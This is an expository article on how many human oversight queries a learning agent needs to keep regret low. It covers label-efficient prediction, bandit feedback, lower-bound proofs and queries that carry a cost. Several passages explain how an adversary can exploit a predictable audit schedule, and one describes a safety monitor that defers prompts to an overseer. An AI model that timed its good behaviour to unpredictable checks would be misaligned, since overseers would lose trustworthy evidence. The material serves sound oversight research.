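# How much human feedback a learning agent needs: lower bounds on oversight queries for low regret

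## What an oversight budget is and how regret measures whether it is enough

An oversight budget is the amount of human judgement that someone is willing to devote to checking an automated agent's actions. People can check only some of these actions. Online learning theory, the part of computer science that studies repeated decisions, has an exact version of this problem. A *learner* (the agent, or the algorithm that steers it) acts in rounds, and an *overseer* reveals how good an action was only when the learner asks. Theorists can then prove how many requests any algorithm needs to keep its total loss close to that of the best policy it might have followed.

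Scalable oversight is the search for techniques that let people assess whether an AI system's actions are good, even when the system is very capable and knowledgeable. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central use of such techniques will be on actions that a person could eventually understand, but that would take too long to investigate one by one. Its budget is per action, meaning the labour that goes into judging a single action. The theory takes the quality of each judgement as given and counts the judgements. The goal is to find the fewest queries that can keep the learner's shortfall from the best policy within a given target.

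### The repeated game

The standard textbook is Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, and the protocol below is theirs in slightly different words (they write "forecaster" for the learner and "label" for what a query reveals). The game lasts T rounds, and T is the *horizon*. Each round has four steps:

1. The environment fixes an outcome, which settles how good or bad every possible action would be, and keeps it hidden.
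2. The learner acts.
3. The learner incurs a loss between 0 and 1, without seeing it.
4. If the learner has made fewer than m queries so far, it may ask the overseer, who then reveals the outcome. If it doesn't ask, it never finds out.

The number m is the *query budget*. The learner makes each query after acting, so the answer can only help in later rounds.

Suppose an agent handles T = 1,000,000 actions a year, and the firm that runs it has N = 100 *candidate policies* for approving them. One policy might allow any payment below a certain size, and another might hold back any action that touches customer records. A correct decision has a loss of 0 and the worst mistake has a loss of 1. Nobody knows at the start of the year which policy is best. If a careful judgement takes ten minutes (an illustrative assumption), judging every action would take about 167,000 hours, roughly a year's work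 for a hundred people.

*Regret*, written R, is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single candidate policy that is best in hindsight. If the best of the hundred rules would have lost 20,000 over the year and the learner lost 23,000, then R = 3,000, and the *average regret* ε = R/T is 0.003 per action.

Regret measures a learner only against the hundred rules, so if all of them are bad, a learner with tiny regret is about as bad as the best one. It also compares the learner's loss with what a rule would have lost on the same outcomes, even if following that rule all year would have led customers or attackers to behave differently.

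How small can regret get if the overseer checks everything? The usual algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy, shrinks the weight by a factor e^(−η × loss) every time the policy incurs a loss, and in each round picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that its expected regret is at most

ln N / η + ηT / 8.

The first term accounts for the agent not knowing at the start which of the N policies is best, and the second accounts for it reacting too strongly to single outcomes. The step size η that minimizes the bound is √(8 ln N / T), which makes the bound √(T ln N / 2). In the running example, η is about 0.006 and the bound is 1,517 in total, or about 0.0015 per action.

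This bound applies to regret averaged over the learner's random choices, so regret in a particular year can be higher. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret exceeds the bound by no more than √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). At 99% confidence this extra term is also 1,517, because 1/δ and N are both 100. A manager who wants 99% assurance should therefore plan for a regret of about 3,000, even if everything is checked.

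### What the learner sees

A learner has *full feedback* when it sees, after every round, what each candidate policy would have lost. With *bandit feedback*, it sees only the loss of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine paid. *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2010) compares these two settings with versions in which the learner gets the same information only on request, at most m times. When feedback is unlimited, the unavoidable regret over T rounds with N policies grows as √(T ln N) under full feedback and as √(TN) under bandit feedback. For a hundred policies, the bandit regret is between four and five times the full-feedback regret, ignoring constants.

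Either one can describe human oversight, depending on what the verdict covers. In the running example, every candidate is a rule for letting an action through or holding it back. Once the overseer says a payment was fraudulent, the firm can score all hundred rules on it, including those it didn't follow. This is full feedback on request, which the literature calls *label-efficient prediction*. If each candidate instead had the agent take a different action, a verdict on the action it took would leave the other ninety-nine candidates unscored, and the learner would be in the bandit game. The theory of partial monitoring describes more complicated arrangements with a table of losses and a table of signals.

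### Who picks the outcomes

The protocol doesn't specify how the outcomes are generated. In the easiest case they are random, with each round drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the past is a fair sample of the future. In the hardest case an *adversary* picks them and can react to the learner's past actions. An oblivious adversary falls between the two, since it can choose any sequence but can't see the learner's choices. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider the oblivious assumption realistic for weather forecasting, where the forecast doesn't affect the weather, and unrealistic for the stock market, where other traders respond. Approval rules are probably closer to the stock market case whenever another party gains by getting an action approved. The guarantee of 1,517, which includes an extra term for bad luck, holds even against an adversary who adapts to the learner's past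 actions.

Against an adversary, the learner has to randomise in two places, one of which is its choice of action. Suppose the only two policies are "always approve" and "always hold back", and the learner is deterministic. The adversary can then predict each decision and make it wrong, so the learner loses all T rounds. One of the two fixed policies is right in each round, so the better of them loses at most T/2 rounds. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, or 500,000 in the example.

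The timing of queries also matters. Suppose audits follow a fixed schedule, say every hundredth action, which gives m = 10,000 checks in a year of T = 1,000,000 actions. Now compare two worlds in which approving is right on every audited round. On the unaudited rounds, approving is always right in the first world and holding back is always right in the second. The audits give the same results in both worlds, so the learner behaves the same way in both. Suppose it holds back on k of the unaudited rounds. In the first world, its regret is at least k. In the second, it loses at least T − m − k, while "always hold back" loses only the m audited rounds, so the learner's regret is at least T − 2m − k. These two bounds add up to T − 2m = 980,000, so regret is at least 490,000 in one of the worlds, compared with 500,000 under the same argument with no audits.

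A simple fix is for the learner to toss a biased coin after each action and ask for feedback only if it comes up heads, which happens with probability m/T, here 1 in 100. The adversary can then no longer predict the checks and time its good behaviour to match them.

### Lower bounds, and how much a query can tell

A guarantee is a proof that some algorithm keeps its regret below a stated amount on every sequence of outcomes. A lower bound means that every algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet, has at least a stated amount of regret on at least one sequence. The *minimax regret*, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee, lies between the two. When the guarantee and the lower bound agree up to a constant factor, theorists regard the question as settled, and a better algorithm can improve only the constant.

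When people check every action, the upper and lower bounds agree very closely. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no algorithm can improve on √(T ln N / 2) in general, even by a constant factor, once the horizon and the number of policies are large. So a firm that sets a regret target far below 0.0015 per action can't reach it in the worst case, however many people it hires. Because the lower bound describes only the worst case, an agent that meets favorable outcomes may need far fewer queries than the theorem requires.

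Proofs of lower bounds usually compare two possible worlds that look alike but call for different behaviour. The learner can do well in both only if it finds out which one it is in, and the overseer's answers are its only evidence. The proof therefore needs a measure of how much evidence one answer provides.

That measure is *relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Take an observation from the first world, divide its probability in that world by its probability in the second, and take the logarithm. The average of this number over the first world's observations is the relative entropy. It is zero when the two worlds make the same predictions. For a coin that lands heads with probability p in one world and q in the other, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give the formula

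kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and they note that it always lies between 2(p − q)² and (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). What matters there is the square. Halve the difference between the coins and each toss carries about a quarter of the evidence.

Suppose a certain kind of action is harmful half the time in one world and 55% of the time in the other. Then each independent query adds kl(0.55, 0.5), or about 0.005, to the total relative entropy. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a decision rule answers "55%" can differ between the two worlds by at most the square root of half that total. A rule that is right 99% of the time in either world needs a difference of 0.98, which requires a total of at least 1.92 and therefore at least 384 queries. If the second figure is 51% instead of 55%, each query adds only 0.0002 and the minimum rises to about 9,600.

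These minimums are not quite attainable. A simple count of harmful cases, with the cut-off halfway between the two rates, is guaranteed to be 99% accurate with about 3,700 queries for the larger gap, nearly ten times the lower bound. However, the necessary and sufficient numbers of queries both grow as one over the square of the gap, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) shows when it uses this coin problem to introduce the method.

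A round in which the learner doesn't ask the overseer for feedback adds no evidence. If the agent takes a million actions and the overseer judges 384 of them, the learner has evidence from only those 384.

### Where the question comes from

Helmbold and Panizza (1997) posed the problem in this form in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*. They had speech recognition and text classification in mind, where a program can collect examples automatically but the correct answers require expensive human expertise. Their learner decides after each prediction whether to request the correct answer, and they count a mistake only when the prediction was wrong and the learner didn't request the answer. They assumed that one of the N candidate policies is never wrong.

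The lower bound has a short proof. Let L be the expected number of queries, at most N/3, where N is the number of policies. Divide the T rounds into 3L equal blocks and give each block its own policy, which predicts 1 in that block and 0 elsewhere. All other policies predict 0 in that block. Now choose one of these 3L policies at random to be perfect, so the correct answer is 1 in its block and 0 elsewhere. With L expected queries, the learner has at most a one-in-three chance of querying in that block. If it doesn't, it predicts 0 like the majority and is wrong for all T/(3L) rounds of the block. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least 2T/(9L).

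In the running example, a learner limited to 33 queries makes at least 6,734 mistakes. The theorem covers learners that follow the majority of the policies not yet ruled out, and Helmbold and Panizza show that this restriction does not significantly hurt them in this setting. Their method, which queries at random when the remaining policies disagree, is guaranteed to make at most about 201,000 mistakes with the same 33 queries, so the theory left a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds at this scale.

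The assumption of a perfect policy is hard to accept for oversight, because one of the firm's hundred rules would have to make a million calls without an error. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz dropped this assumption in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (2005; conference version 2004). For a fixed budget of m queries over T decisions, with N policies to choose from, they found matching upper and lower bounds on regret of order T√(ln N / m). Audibert and Bubeck later gave a simpler proof of the lower bound and tightened the guarantee on expected regret.

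More recent work changes when the learner asks. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) gives algorithms that can use far fewer queries than standard procedures while still achieving optimal regret in the worst case. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the learner queries before acting and the overseer names the best action for that round, so a query can also prevent a mistake in that round.

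## How many queries are needed when asking is free but limited

Suppose the firm in the running example can have 10,000 of its million actions judged this year. The judgements cost nothing extra, so it has no reason to leave any unused. The matching bounds of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues put the minimax regret at order T√(ln N / m), which is about √(T/m) times what it would be if people checked every action. For the firm, which has one action in a hundred checked, the unavoidable regret is about ten times as large.

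### An algorithm that asks at random

The algorithm that reaches this rate picks policies exactly as the weighting algorithm for full feedback does, with every weight starting at 1. Only the update is different. Write q = m/T for the share of actions the overseer can judge. After each action, the learner takes these steps:

1. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability q. On tails, leave the weights alone.
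2. On heads, ask the overseer and work out what each policy would have lost.
3. Divide each loss by q and multiply the policy's weight by e^(−η × loss / q).

With 10,000 queries, q is 0.01, so a mistake on a checked action counts as a hundred mistakes. The best step size η for this budget is about 0.0003, so a policy loses about 3% of its weight each time the overseer's answer shows it to be wrong.

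Dividing by q makes the estimated loss correct on average. The estimate is loss/q with probability q and zero otherwise, so its mean is q × loss/q = loss. This holds in every round, whatever happened before, because the learner tosses the coin after the environment has fixed the outcome. But the estimate is noisy, and its square averages loss²/q, which can be as large as 1/q, or 100 in the example.

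That noise is where the rate comes from. The proof in *Prediction Learning and Games* follows the total weight of all the policies, which starts at N. At the end it is at least e^(−ηL), where L is the best policy's total estimated loss, because that policy's own weight is part of the total. So the logarithm of the total weight falls by at most ηL + ln N. But each answer from the overseer lowers the logarithm by at least η times the learner's own estimated loss, minus a correction of η²/2 times the average squared estimate. Combining the two and averaging over the coin tosses gives an expected regret of at most

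ln N / η + ηT / (2q).

Under full feedback the second term was ηT/8. The important change is the q in the denominator, which comes from the squared estimates. Setting η = √(2q ln N / T) makes the whole bound equal to T√(2 ln N / m). For 10,000 queries the bound is about 30,300, or 0.030 per action.

Audibert and Bubeck use a sharper inequality at the correction step and get ηT/(8q). This halves the guarantee to T√(ln N / (2m)), about 15,200 in the example. When m = T, it equals the full-feedback guarantee of √(T ln N / 2).

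Both results treat m as the average number of queries, so the actual number can exceed m. A firm with a hard limit can slightly lower the probability of each query. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* subtracts √(2m ln(4/δ)) from m before dividing by T. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the firm plans for an average of 9,704 queries and has at most a 1.25% chance of exceeding 10,000. The book also describes a "lazy" version, in which the learner keeps following the same policy until the next answer arrives. Against an oblivious adversary, this version has the same guarantee on expected regret, and the firm changes its approval rule at most once per query, which would matter if it had to explain the rule to customers.

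### Why no algorithm can do much better

There are two policies, "always approve" and "always hold back", and the learner is in one of two equally likely worlds, A and B. Each action is harmful with probability ½ + γ in A and ½ − γ in B, independently of the others. Holding back is the better policy in A, and approving is better in B.

In either world, choosing the wrong side raises the expected loss of a round from ½ − γ to ½ + γ, an increase of 2γ. The expected regret is therefore at least 2γ times the expected number of rounds on the wrong side.

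How often must the learner be on the wrong side? The relative entropy between the two worlds is about 8γ² per answer when γ is small, and a round without a query adds nothing. The learner may choose when to ask, and may base the choice on earlier answers, but every outcome is a fresh toss of the same coin, so no round is more informative than another. After at most m queries the total is at most 8mγ². By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that the learner holds back in a given round can then differ between the two worlds by at most

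√(8mγ² / 2) = 2γ√m.

If the learner behaves almost the same way in both worlds, it must often be wrong in one of them. Its two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − 2γ√m, so averaged over the worlds it errs with probability at least half of that. This is true of every round, even the last one, when the learner has all its answers. Over T rounds, the expected regret is at least

2γ × T × (1 − 2γ√m)/2 = γT(1 − 2γ√m).

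The proof can use any γ. If γ is large, m answers are enough to tell the worlds apart, and if it is tiny, mistakes add little regret. The worst value for the learner is γ = 1/(4√m), which gives a lower bound on regret of T/(8√m).

This bound is an average over randomly drawn outcomes, so at least one sequence of outcomes is that bad. It also holds for randomised learners, because a randomised learner chooses at random among deterministic ones and the bound applies to each of them. *Prediction Learning and Games* uses the same two worlds and the same γ, but directly calculates how often a majority vote over the answers is wrong, which improves the constant slightly and gives a bound of 0.14 T/√m.

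With 10,000 queries, γ is 0.0025, so actions are harmful 50.25% of the time in one world and 49.75% in the other. 10,000 answers aren't enough to reliably tell the two worlds apart, and the regret is at least 1,400. In the proof, the number of rounds only determines how many times the learner repeats its mistake.

In the worst case, choosing carefully when to ask doesn't help, and Castro and colleagues describe the optimal strategy there as flipping a coin to decide whether to ask. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, proved a similar result for a safety monitor that must either classify a prompt itself or pass it to an overseer. Against an adversary, a query rate that adapts to past answers and the current prompt can't improve on a fixed rate. The two worlds are an extreme case, though, because their losses are flips of near-fair coins, which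 vary about as much as losses between 0 and 1 can. Mitra and Gopalan (2019) show in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* that when the best policy's losses vary less, the square root of that variation can replace one factor of √T in the guarantee.

### More policies

The lower bound so far has no ln N factor. To see where ln N comes from, suppose the firm's actions fall into six kinds (payments, refunds, data exports and so on), each with its own hidden bias towards harmful or harmless. A policy is then a list of six decisions, one for each kind. There are 2⁶ = 64 such policies, so the firm's hundred candidates can include all of them.

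The learner now has six two-world puzzles and, on average, m/6 queries for each. A learner that concentrates its queries on some puzzles does worse on the rest. Replacing m with m/6 in the argument above allows each bias to be √6 times as large, so the regret is at least T√6/(8√m), or about 3,060 with 10,000 queries. For N policies of this form, the bound is T√(log₂ N)/(8√m). *Prediction Learning and Games* proves its general lower bound with the same construction, but its cruder estimates give a constant of 0.0384 instead of 0.125.

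Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues originally got the logarithm from a refined version of Fano's lemma. Suppose someone must guess which of N equally likely alternatives is true after receiving I units of information, measured as relative entropy. By Fano's lemma, the guess is correct with probability at most (I + ln 2)/ln(N − 1). Reliably identifying one of a hundred alternatives therefore takes information of order ln 100.

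Audibert and Bubeck found a shorter proof that needs only the basic lemma. They set up N worlds. In each world a different policy is right with probability ½ + γ, and all the others are right with probability ½ − γ. An answer from the overseer adds about 8γ² to the information, so the learner follows the right policy in at most a share

(8mγ² + ln 2) / ln(N − 1)

of the rounds, averaged over the worlds. When N is large, γ can be as big as a constant times √(ln N / m) before this share reaches one half. Each wrong round costs 2γ, and the product is again of order T√(ln N / m). For two or three policies the basic lemma gives no information, so there they use Pinsker's inequality instead. They first prove the bound for deterministic learners and then average it over the learner's random choices, which removes a complicated step from the original proof. Their result for all N is 0.03 T√(ln N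 / m), provided that m is at least N.

The set of candidate policies can be infinite. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends each prompt to one of several language models. Human reviewers, or a stronger model acting as judge, can evaluate the responses at most m times. A routing policy consists of numerical coefficients on d features of the prompt, so there are infinitely many policies, and d replaces ln N as the measure of how much there is to learn. When each evaluation covers the responses of all the models, regret is guaranteed to be at most of order dT/√m, apart from logarithmic factors. The lower bound is of order T√d/√m, which has the same dependence on m but is smaller by a factor of √d.

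Their learner can safely ask at regular intervals, even though an adversary could exploit a similar audit schedule, because response quality in their setting follows a fixed linear rule plus noise and the learner may ask about any earlier prompt. It picks the prompt it would learn most from. Wei and colleagues point out that a learner that asks only about the current prompt could have regret proportional to T, because an adversary could send one sort of prompt in the feedback rounds and a completely different sort in all the others.

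### When a verdict covers only one action

In the *label-efficient bandit*, where the learner receives bandit feedback only on request, Audibert and Bubeck show that the minimax regret against an oblivious adversary is of order T√(N/m).

The only change to the algorithm is that it divides the observed loss by the probability with which the learner chose that action, as well as by q, because the learner now sees a policy's loss only if it both follows the policy and asks. The lower bound starts from a case in which all N policies are equally good. The m verdicts are spread over N policies, so some policy receives at most m/N of them. If that policy is instead better than the rest by about √(N/m), the learner can't reliably detect the difference. With 10,000 queries and a hundred policies, each policy gets a hundred verdicts on average, and an advantage of several percentage points can go undetected.

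Ignoring constants, bandit feedback requires N/ln N times as many queries as feedback that scores every policy to reach the same regret, or about 22 times as many for a hundred policies. If a firm can get verdicts that it can use to score every candidate rule, it should do so before it hires more reviewers. For example, it could ask reviewers "was this payment fraudulent?" instead of "was it right to block this?" when the answer to the second question doesn't determine what the other rules would have lost.

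### From a regret target to a number of queries

Managers usually start from the other end, with a target for average regret. Setting T√(2 ln N / m) equal to εT, the horizon cancels and leaves

m = 2 ln N / ε².

For a hundred candidate policies and ε = 0.01, this is about 92,000 queries. The number is the same for a million actions as for a billion, and with a billion the overseer would see about one action in 10,900. Halving ε to 0.005 takes four times as many queries, about 368,000. At ε = 0.01, going from a hundred policies to ten thousand only doubles the number of queries. The lower bound has the same form, so on the order of ln N / ε² queries are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

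A thousand times as many actions need no more oversight, partly because the same average regret allows a larger total. An average regret of 0.01 allows a total of 10,000 over a million actions and 10 million over a billion. The benchmark is also still one fixed policy for the whole run, and over a billion actions circumstances have more time to change and make any fixed policy a poor choice.

A firm that cares instead about its total regret can keep it at order √T by checking everything. Castro and colleagues note that a learner can match that rate only if m grows in proportion to T. Under the two-policy lower bound, the firm must make at least 8,500 queries, or 0.85% of its actions, to have any chance of guaranteeing the full-feedback figure of 1,517. With a billion actions, the same percentage is 8.5 million queries.

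At the other extreme, suppose the firm only wants its average regret to approach zero with probability 1 over a run of unknown length. *Prediction Learning and Games* shows that it is enough for the number of queries to grow slightly faster than log₂ T × log₂ log₂ T. The learner divides time into epochs, each twice as long as the last, and starts afresh in each. A run of T rounds has about log₂ T epochs. The number of queries per epoch has to grow slightly faster than the logarithm of the epoch's number, so that the chance of a bad epoch shrinks quickly enough for bad epochs to eventually stop.

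For a million actions, log₂ T × log₂ log₂ T is only 86, and for a billion it is 147. These figures are unsuitable as query budgets because the guarantee on expected regret with 86 queries is about 0.33 per action, which is useless for approving payments. The theorem describes regret in the limit as T grows and doesn't guarantee a particular level after any given number of actions.

### Rates and constants

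The figure of 92,000 queries concerns expected regret. A firm that wants 95% confidence needs a high-probability guarantee. *Prediction Learning and Games* gives one: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner makes at most m queries and its regret is at most 8T√(ln(4N/δ) / m). With δ = 0.05 and a target of 0.01 per action, this guarantee requires about 5.8 million queries, which is more than the firm's one million actions.

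The target may still be within reach, because the formula can be loose. If the firm checked every action, the formula would give 0.024 per action, nearly nine times the ordinary full-feedback guarantee of about 0.0027 at 95% confidence. The formula's proof makes separate allowances for errors in the learner's estimated loss and in the estimated losses of all hundred policies, and rounds up along the way.

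A tighter calculation is possible if the adversary fixes all outcomes in advance. Take 300,000 queries on average, and combine Audibert and Bubeck's sharper bound for the weighting algorithm with Bernstein's inequality, which limits a sum of random errors by means of their variance. At 95% confidence, the regret then has three parts:

- about 2,800 for finding out which policy is best
- about 5,200 for bad luck in which actions the overseer happens to check
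- about 1,400 for bad luck in the learner's own random choices

The total is about 9,400, under the target of 10,000, so 300,000 queries are enough. This is about a nineteenth of the number the published formula requires.

The table gives the results for a hundred policies and a million actions. The two lower-bound rows mean that no algorithm can guarantee the target with fewer queries than shown, or use 10,000 queries to guarantee a smaller regret than shown.

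| Result | Queries for an average regret of 0.01 | Average regret with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, two policies | 196 | 0.0014 |
| Lower bound, six kinds of action | 940 | 0.0031 |
| Expected regret, Audibert and Bubeck | 23,000 | 0.015 |
| Expected regret, *Prediction Learning and Games* | 92,000 | 0.030 |
| 95% confidence, outcomes fixed in advance | 300,000 | 0.046 |
| 95% confidence, Audibert and Bubeck | 2.2 million | 0.15 |
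| 95% confidence, *Prediction Learning and Games* | 5.8 million | 0.24 |

In every row, regret falls as one over the square root of the number of queries, apart from small corrections. This rule is a safe guide to how the query budget should change when the regret target changes. The constants are less certain. For expected regret, the number of queries needed in the worst case is somewhere between 940 and 23,000. At ten minutes per judgement, that is between a month and about two years of one person's work.

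A regret bound with a better rate can still give a weaker guarantee. In the bandit game, exponential weights have a regret of at most T√(3.2 N ln N / m). Audibert and Bubeck designed a different weighting rule that removes the ln N, and its bound is 8T√(N/m). The new bound is smaller only when ln N exceeds 20, which means more than 485 million policies. For a hundred policies and a target regret of 0.01 per round, the older bound guarantees the target with 14.7 million queries, while the proved minimum is 1,600.

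Performance on real data is often better than the theory guarantees. Skalse and colleagues tested their monitor on 6,404 prompts rewritten to disguise harmful requests. The monitor outputs a set of possible risk categories for each prompt, and it can learn the correct category only by handing the prompt over, which it did about 5% of the time. In one configuration, with 64 candidate thresholds, their theorem guarantees that the set will contain the correct category for about 48% of prompts on average, counting every prompt handed over as a miss. The measured figure was 72%.

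## How many queries to make when each one has a price

When a firm pays for each judgement, at some point another one costs more than the mistakes it prevents. To compare the two costs, let c be the price of a query as a fraction of the loss from the worst possible mistake. If a ten-minute judgement costs $10 and the worst mistake costs $500, c is 0.02. The learner now decides how many queries to make, and its *total regret* is its ordinary regret plus c for each query.

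The benchmark policy pays nothing for queries because, as Zolghadr, Bartók and colleagues (2013) explain in *Online Learning with Costly Features and Labels*, the best policy in hindsight doesn't need to see its losses. Charging it the query price c in each of the T rounds would subtract cT from the learner's regret and make the problem much too easy. The paper proves that with this benchmark, a positive price raises the growth of minimax regret from about √T to about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

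### A game in which looking costs as much as a mistake

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2006), in *Regret Minimization Under Partial Monitoring*, prove a lower bound of this order using a small game. In the firm's terms, the agent has three options. Approving loses 1 if the action is harmful and 0 otherwise, and holding back does the reverse. Neither reveals whether the action was harmful. Escalating does reveal it, but always loses 1. Escalating never lowers the loss in the current round, so its only value is the information.

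Take the two worlds from the free-query argument, in which actions are harmful with probability ½ + γ or ½ − γ. The right decision loses ½ − γ on average. Each escalation therefore adds ½ + γ to the regret, and each wrong decision adds 2γ. Suppose the learner escalates m times on average. Its behaviour in any round can differ between the worlds by at most 2γ√m, so without the escalated rounds to consider, it would make at least T(1 − 2γ√m)/2 wrong decisions. Some escalations take the place of a wrong decision, which lowers this count by at most m/2. The regret, averaged over the two worlds, is then at least

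m(½ + γ) + 2γ × (T(1 − 2γ√m)/2 − m/2) = m/2 + γT(1 − 2γ√m).

The learner can choose m as it goes, so the proof has to fix γ first. With γ = 1/(2T^(1/3)), the expression is smallest at m = T^(2/3)/4, where it equals (3/8)T^(2/3). For a million actions, γ is 0.005 and the learner's best choice is 2,500 escalations, which add at least 1,250 to its regret. The remaining uncertainty adds at least another 2,500, so no learner can guarantee a regret below 3,750. Escalating less often would add more regret from mistakes than it saves on queries, and escalating more often would do the reverse. The theorem in the 2006 paper has a constant of 1/5 instead of 3/8, which gives a bound of 2,000.

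The matching strategy is the random-query algorithm, except that the learner decides at random before each action whether to escalate instead of following a policy. It escalates with probability of order 1/T^(1/3). Each escalation adds at most 1 to the regret, so the total is at most m + T√(2 ln 2 / m), where m is the expected number of escalations. For a million actions, the best m is about 7,000, or one action in 142, which gives an upper bound of about 21,100. This is between five and six times the lower bound, but both bounds grow as T^(2/3), so no algorithm can improve the rate.

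### The best number of queries

In this game escalation replaces the agent's action, whereas the firm in the running example pays for a verdict on an action the agent has already taken. The trade-off is almost the same. With N candidate policies and a verdict that scores all of them, the guarantee on total regret is

cm + T√(2 ln N / m).

One more query adds c to the first term and takes about T√(2 ln N) / (2m^(3/2)) off the second. The firm should go on asking until the two are equal, which happens at

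m = (T√(2 ln N) / (2c))^(2/3).

At the best number of queries, queries account for one third of the total regret and mistakes for two thirds, whatever the price c of each query. The best number of queries grows as (T/c)^(2/3), and total regret grows as c^(1/3)T^(2/3).

For a hundred policies, a million actions and c = 1, the formula gives about 13,200 queries and a total regret of about 39,600. If the price falls tenfold, to 0.1, the best number of queries rises to about 61,300, but the firm's spending on them falls from 13,200 to 6,100, and the total regret falls to about 18,400. At the more realistic price of 0.02, the firm should make about 179,000 queries, for a total regret of about 10,800. Below a price of about 0.0015, the formula gives more queries than there are actions, so the firm should check every action. If the worst mistake costs $500, this threshold is about 76 cents per judgement.

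These totals are guarantees, and the true minimum may be lower. Repeating the two-world argument with a price of c per query on top of the ordinary loss gives a lower bound of 0.47 c^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 4,700 when c = 1. If the firm's actions fall into six kinds, each with its own hidden bias, the bound applies separately to each kind with a sixth of the actions, and the six bounds add up to about 8,600. Audibert and Bubeck's sharper guarantee for the same weighting algorithm lowers the upper bound from 39,600 to about 25,000, with 8,300 queries. If the hundred policies include every combination of decisions for the six kinds, the smallest total regret that any algorithm can guarantee is therefore between 8,600 and 25,000.

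The best number of queries depends on the horizon, unlike the number needed to reach a fixed target of average regret. At c = 1, the best number is 1.32 million for a billion actions, a hundred times as many as for a million actions, because each answer improves more later decisions. But as the horizon grows from a million to a billion actions, queries fall from 1.3% to 0.13% of all actions, and total regret per action falls from 0.04 to 0.004.

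### Asking too much and asking too little

A firm will rarely make exactly the best number of queries. The table shows how the guarantee changes when it makes more or fewer, with c = 1 and a million actions.

| Queries | Paid for queries | Regret from mistakes, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,320 | 1,320 | 83,500 | 84,800 |
| 6,600 | 6,600 | 37,400 | 44,000 |
| 13,200 | 13,200 | 26,400 | 39,600 |
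| 26,400 | 26,400 | 18,700 | 45,100 |
| 132,000 | 132,000 | 8,400 | 140,400 |

Making half or twice the best number of queries adds only 11% to 14% to the combined total of spending on queries and losses from mistakes. Being off by a factor of ten adds far more, and ten times too many queries is worse than ten times too few, because spending rises in proportion to the number of queries while losses from mistakes fall only with its square root.

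This tolerance is useful because c is hard to estimate. A firm knows what it pays reviewers, but the cost of its worst mistake may include lost customers or a lawsuit. If its estimate of c is off by a factor of two, the number of queries will be off by a factor of about 1.6, and the guaranteed total will be at most 6% above the best one. An estimate that is off by a factor of a hundred would raise the total far more.

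### When to stop

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, study the same trade-off with scalable oversight in mind. One example is moderating short-lived messages, where the system must decide before anyone can review them, but a person can assess the decision afterwards for a price. Outcomes in their setting are random, and a query reveals only the reward of the action taken. They prove that total regret must grow at least as fast as c^(1/3)T^(2/3).

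Their simplest algorithm asks for feedback in each of the first n rounds and then never again. If a standard bandit algorithm has regret of at most K√n after n rounds with feedback, the best n is (TK/(2c))^(2/3), which is the formula above with K in place of √(2 ln N). Asking early makes sense when outcomes are random, since every later decision benefits, but this schedule fails against an adversary, as does any other predictable schedule.

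A number fixed in advance also ignores what the answers turn out to be. Suppose the average rewards of two actions differ by Δ. Telling them apart takes up to about 8 ln(4T/δ)/Δ² queries, where δ is the allowed probability of error, and choosing the wrong one for the whole run costs ΔT. A large difference is cheap to detect. A tiny one is expensive to detect but hardly matters. The two costs are equal at

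Δ = (8c ln(4T/δ) / T)^(1/3),

which Tucker and colleagues call the "worth-it width". For a million actions, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.053. Their learner stops asking once it has a clear winner, or once it can rule out that any other action is better than its current choice by more than this width.

In simulations with two actions, the learner was also tested without the second of these stopping conditions. It did about as well as before when the actions were very different, but much worse when they were similar, because it kept making queries to find out which was better when the answer mattered little. An older heuristic by Krueger and colleagues stops querying sooner. This helps over short horizons and when the actions are nearly equal, but the heuristic settles on the wrong action more often, which loses more reward as the horizon or the difference between the actions grows.

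Another rule weighs the cost of each query separately. The learner asks only if the answer would lower its upper bound on the remaining regret by more than the query's cost, c. On records of which news articles Yahoo's visitors clicked, this rule did as well as a regression model given all the data for free, even after paying for its queries. The algorithm with a fixed number of queries did poorly on the same data because it asked too often. It sets that number using a worst-case constant that was far too pessimistic for these data.

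### Paying for each action's loss separately

A firm may have to pay for each candidate's score separately, for instance if every candidate drafts a different reply to the customer and a reviewer must read each one. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, introduced this game. In each round the learner takes one of N actions and may observe the rewards of as many actions as it likes, including ones it didn't take, at a price of c each. Their algorithm's total regret is at most of order

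(cN ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(T ln N),

even against an adversary, and they prove that nothing but the logarithmic factors can be improved. The second term is the familiar full-feedback regret, which is all that remains when observations are free. In the first, cN stands where the earlier formula had c, because cN is what it costs to look at all N actions once. For a hundred actions this multiplies the leading term by 100^(1/3), or about 4.6.

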